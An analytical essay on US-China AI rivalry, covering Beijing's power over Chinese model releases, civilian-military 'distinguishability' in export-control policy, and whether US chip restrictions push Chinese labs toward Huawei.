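An analyst who sees China as many actors may expect its companies to resist orders they would actually obey. Matt Sheehan recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals, which were essentially licences. The process has since become more like registration, though companies must still run a series of tests, mostly on political content, and submit the results. Someone who looked only at the recent record could conclude that Beijing doesn't stop releases. Sheehan thinks the same bureaucracy could deal fairly smoothly with a Chinese model that had dangerous hacking abilities.

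This error could hurt countries that build on Chinese models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026 and had some government funding, is based on DeepSeek's V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. If Beijing restricted new open releases, developers could keep the models they had downloaded but would not get later ones. A government that expected DeepSeek and Alibaba to defy such an order might not have prepared an alternative. Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale is a reason not to count on the companies defying it.

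Analysts who see Chinese companies as independent may also dismiss the military use of commercial work. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. An AI model or chip bought for business can often serve these agencies too.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses the term "distinguishability" for how easily a foreign state can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. This depends partly on the technology, but Kot argues that it also depends on how far a country's companies serve the state's aims and how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. When both ties are strong, foreign states can't easily rule out a military purpose, and they may respond with restrictions even if the purpose is peaceful.

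Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports to China for civilian use and deny those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. Kot argues that officials found this distinction harder to maintain as Xi's policies brought Chinese companies, the state and the military closer together. In October 2022 the US government sharply restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, saying that the Chinese military had used supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Critics replied that the damage to China's economy would be out of proportion to these military concerns.

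Kot explains how American officials came to see Chinese companies but doesn't measure how often those companies passed technology to the military. Kot also warns that a study of one country may exaggerate the contrast between a free-market United States and a state-capitalist China. Chinese officials looking at American labs that supply the Pentagon would have some of the same trouble telling civilian from military work.

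A government may have good reason to treat a rival as more united than it believes the rival is. Suppose refusing to sell chips to a company that would use them peacefully does one unit of harm, through lost sales and goodwill, while selling chips that end up with the army does ten. Refusing is then better whenever the chance that the chips will reach the army is above one in 11, or about 9%. Jervis made the same point about hostility, arguing that officials who overestimate it wouldn't necessarily benefit from correcting the error, because underestimating it might harm them more.

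The precaution can still mislead people later. An official who inherits a ban on sales to all Chinese companies may assume someone found that they all worked for the army, when the people who imposed the ban thought one in ten might.

### Whether outside pressure unites a rival

Treating a rival as united can help unite it. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to help Huawei improve its own. If foreign governments cut off the supply, the lab and Huawei need each other, even without orders from Beijing to cooperate. American limits on investment may have had a similar effect, since they contributed to foreign investors pulling out, which left Chinese startups more dependent on the state.

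Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, from December 2026, gives several examples of labs and chipmakers working together. The founder of MiniMax said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on its new M4 model, and a Huawei engineer described how Huawei's and MiniMax's products work together. Meituan, a delivery company, trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, and ByteDance also used domestic chips to complete the first stage of training for one series of models. An analyst told the newspaper that Chinese AI was moving "beyond single-company efforts toward system-level integration".

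The Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese industry as united, but these are specific claims about named companies. They are better evidence that companies are switching chips than of why. State-owned China Telecom also trained a model entirely on Huawei's chips, and it might have done so without any American pressure. Beijing had also been promoting self-reliance for years, and in 2026 it kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed. For much of that year, both governments were keeping Chinese labs away from Nvidia's better chips.

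Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales offers a rough test of whether US export controls had changed what Chinese labs wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted far more chips than Chinese officials would let in, whereas labs committed to self-reliance should have shown little interest. The controls had evidently changed what the labs could buy more than what they preferred. Chinese officials, by contrast, stayed committed to self-reliance after Washington relaxed its limits, though this doesn't show whether three years of controls had strengthened that commitment.

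Researchers could separate the effects of existing policy and foreign pressure by comparing restricted chips with other components that Beijing also wanted to produce at home but that Chinese firms could still import freely. Suppose domestic suppliers' market share rose from 20% to 50% for the restricted chips and from 20% to 40% for the other components. Existing policy would account for about 20 percentage points of the increase for chips, and foreign pressure for the other 10.

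Even this comparison could exaggerate the effect of pressure. If Washington chose to restrict the products on which Chinese companies and the state were already working most closely, domestic suppliers might have gained more ground with those products even without controls. This is a serious possibility because, in Kot's history, closer ties within China helped bring about the broader American controls. Chinese integration and American restrictions may each lead to more of the other.

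Pressure can also lead companies to defy their own government. When imported chips became scarce, some Chinese buyers paid unofficial sellers for H200s that regulators were trying to keep out. Sanctions on particular companies might instead make those companies depend on Beijing's protection. When Semafor published *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Washington was threatening to sanction Chinese AI firms and Beijing was promising to retaliate.

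If both governments let Chinese labs buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked, the labs' choices would show how much of this cooperation had depended on pressure. Labs that went straight back to Nvidia would have worked with Huawei only because they had to. Labs that stayed with Huawei might have come to share Beijing's aim, or might just find it too expensive to switch. According to the Global Times, Chinese developers now consider the memory of domestic chips when they first design a model, so switching back could mean redesigning much of their work.
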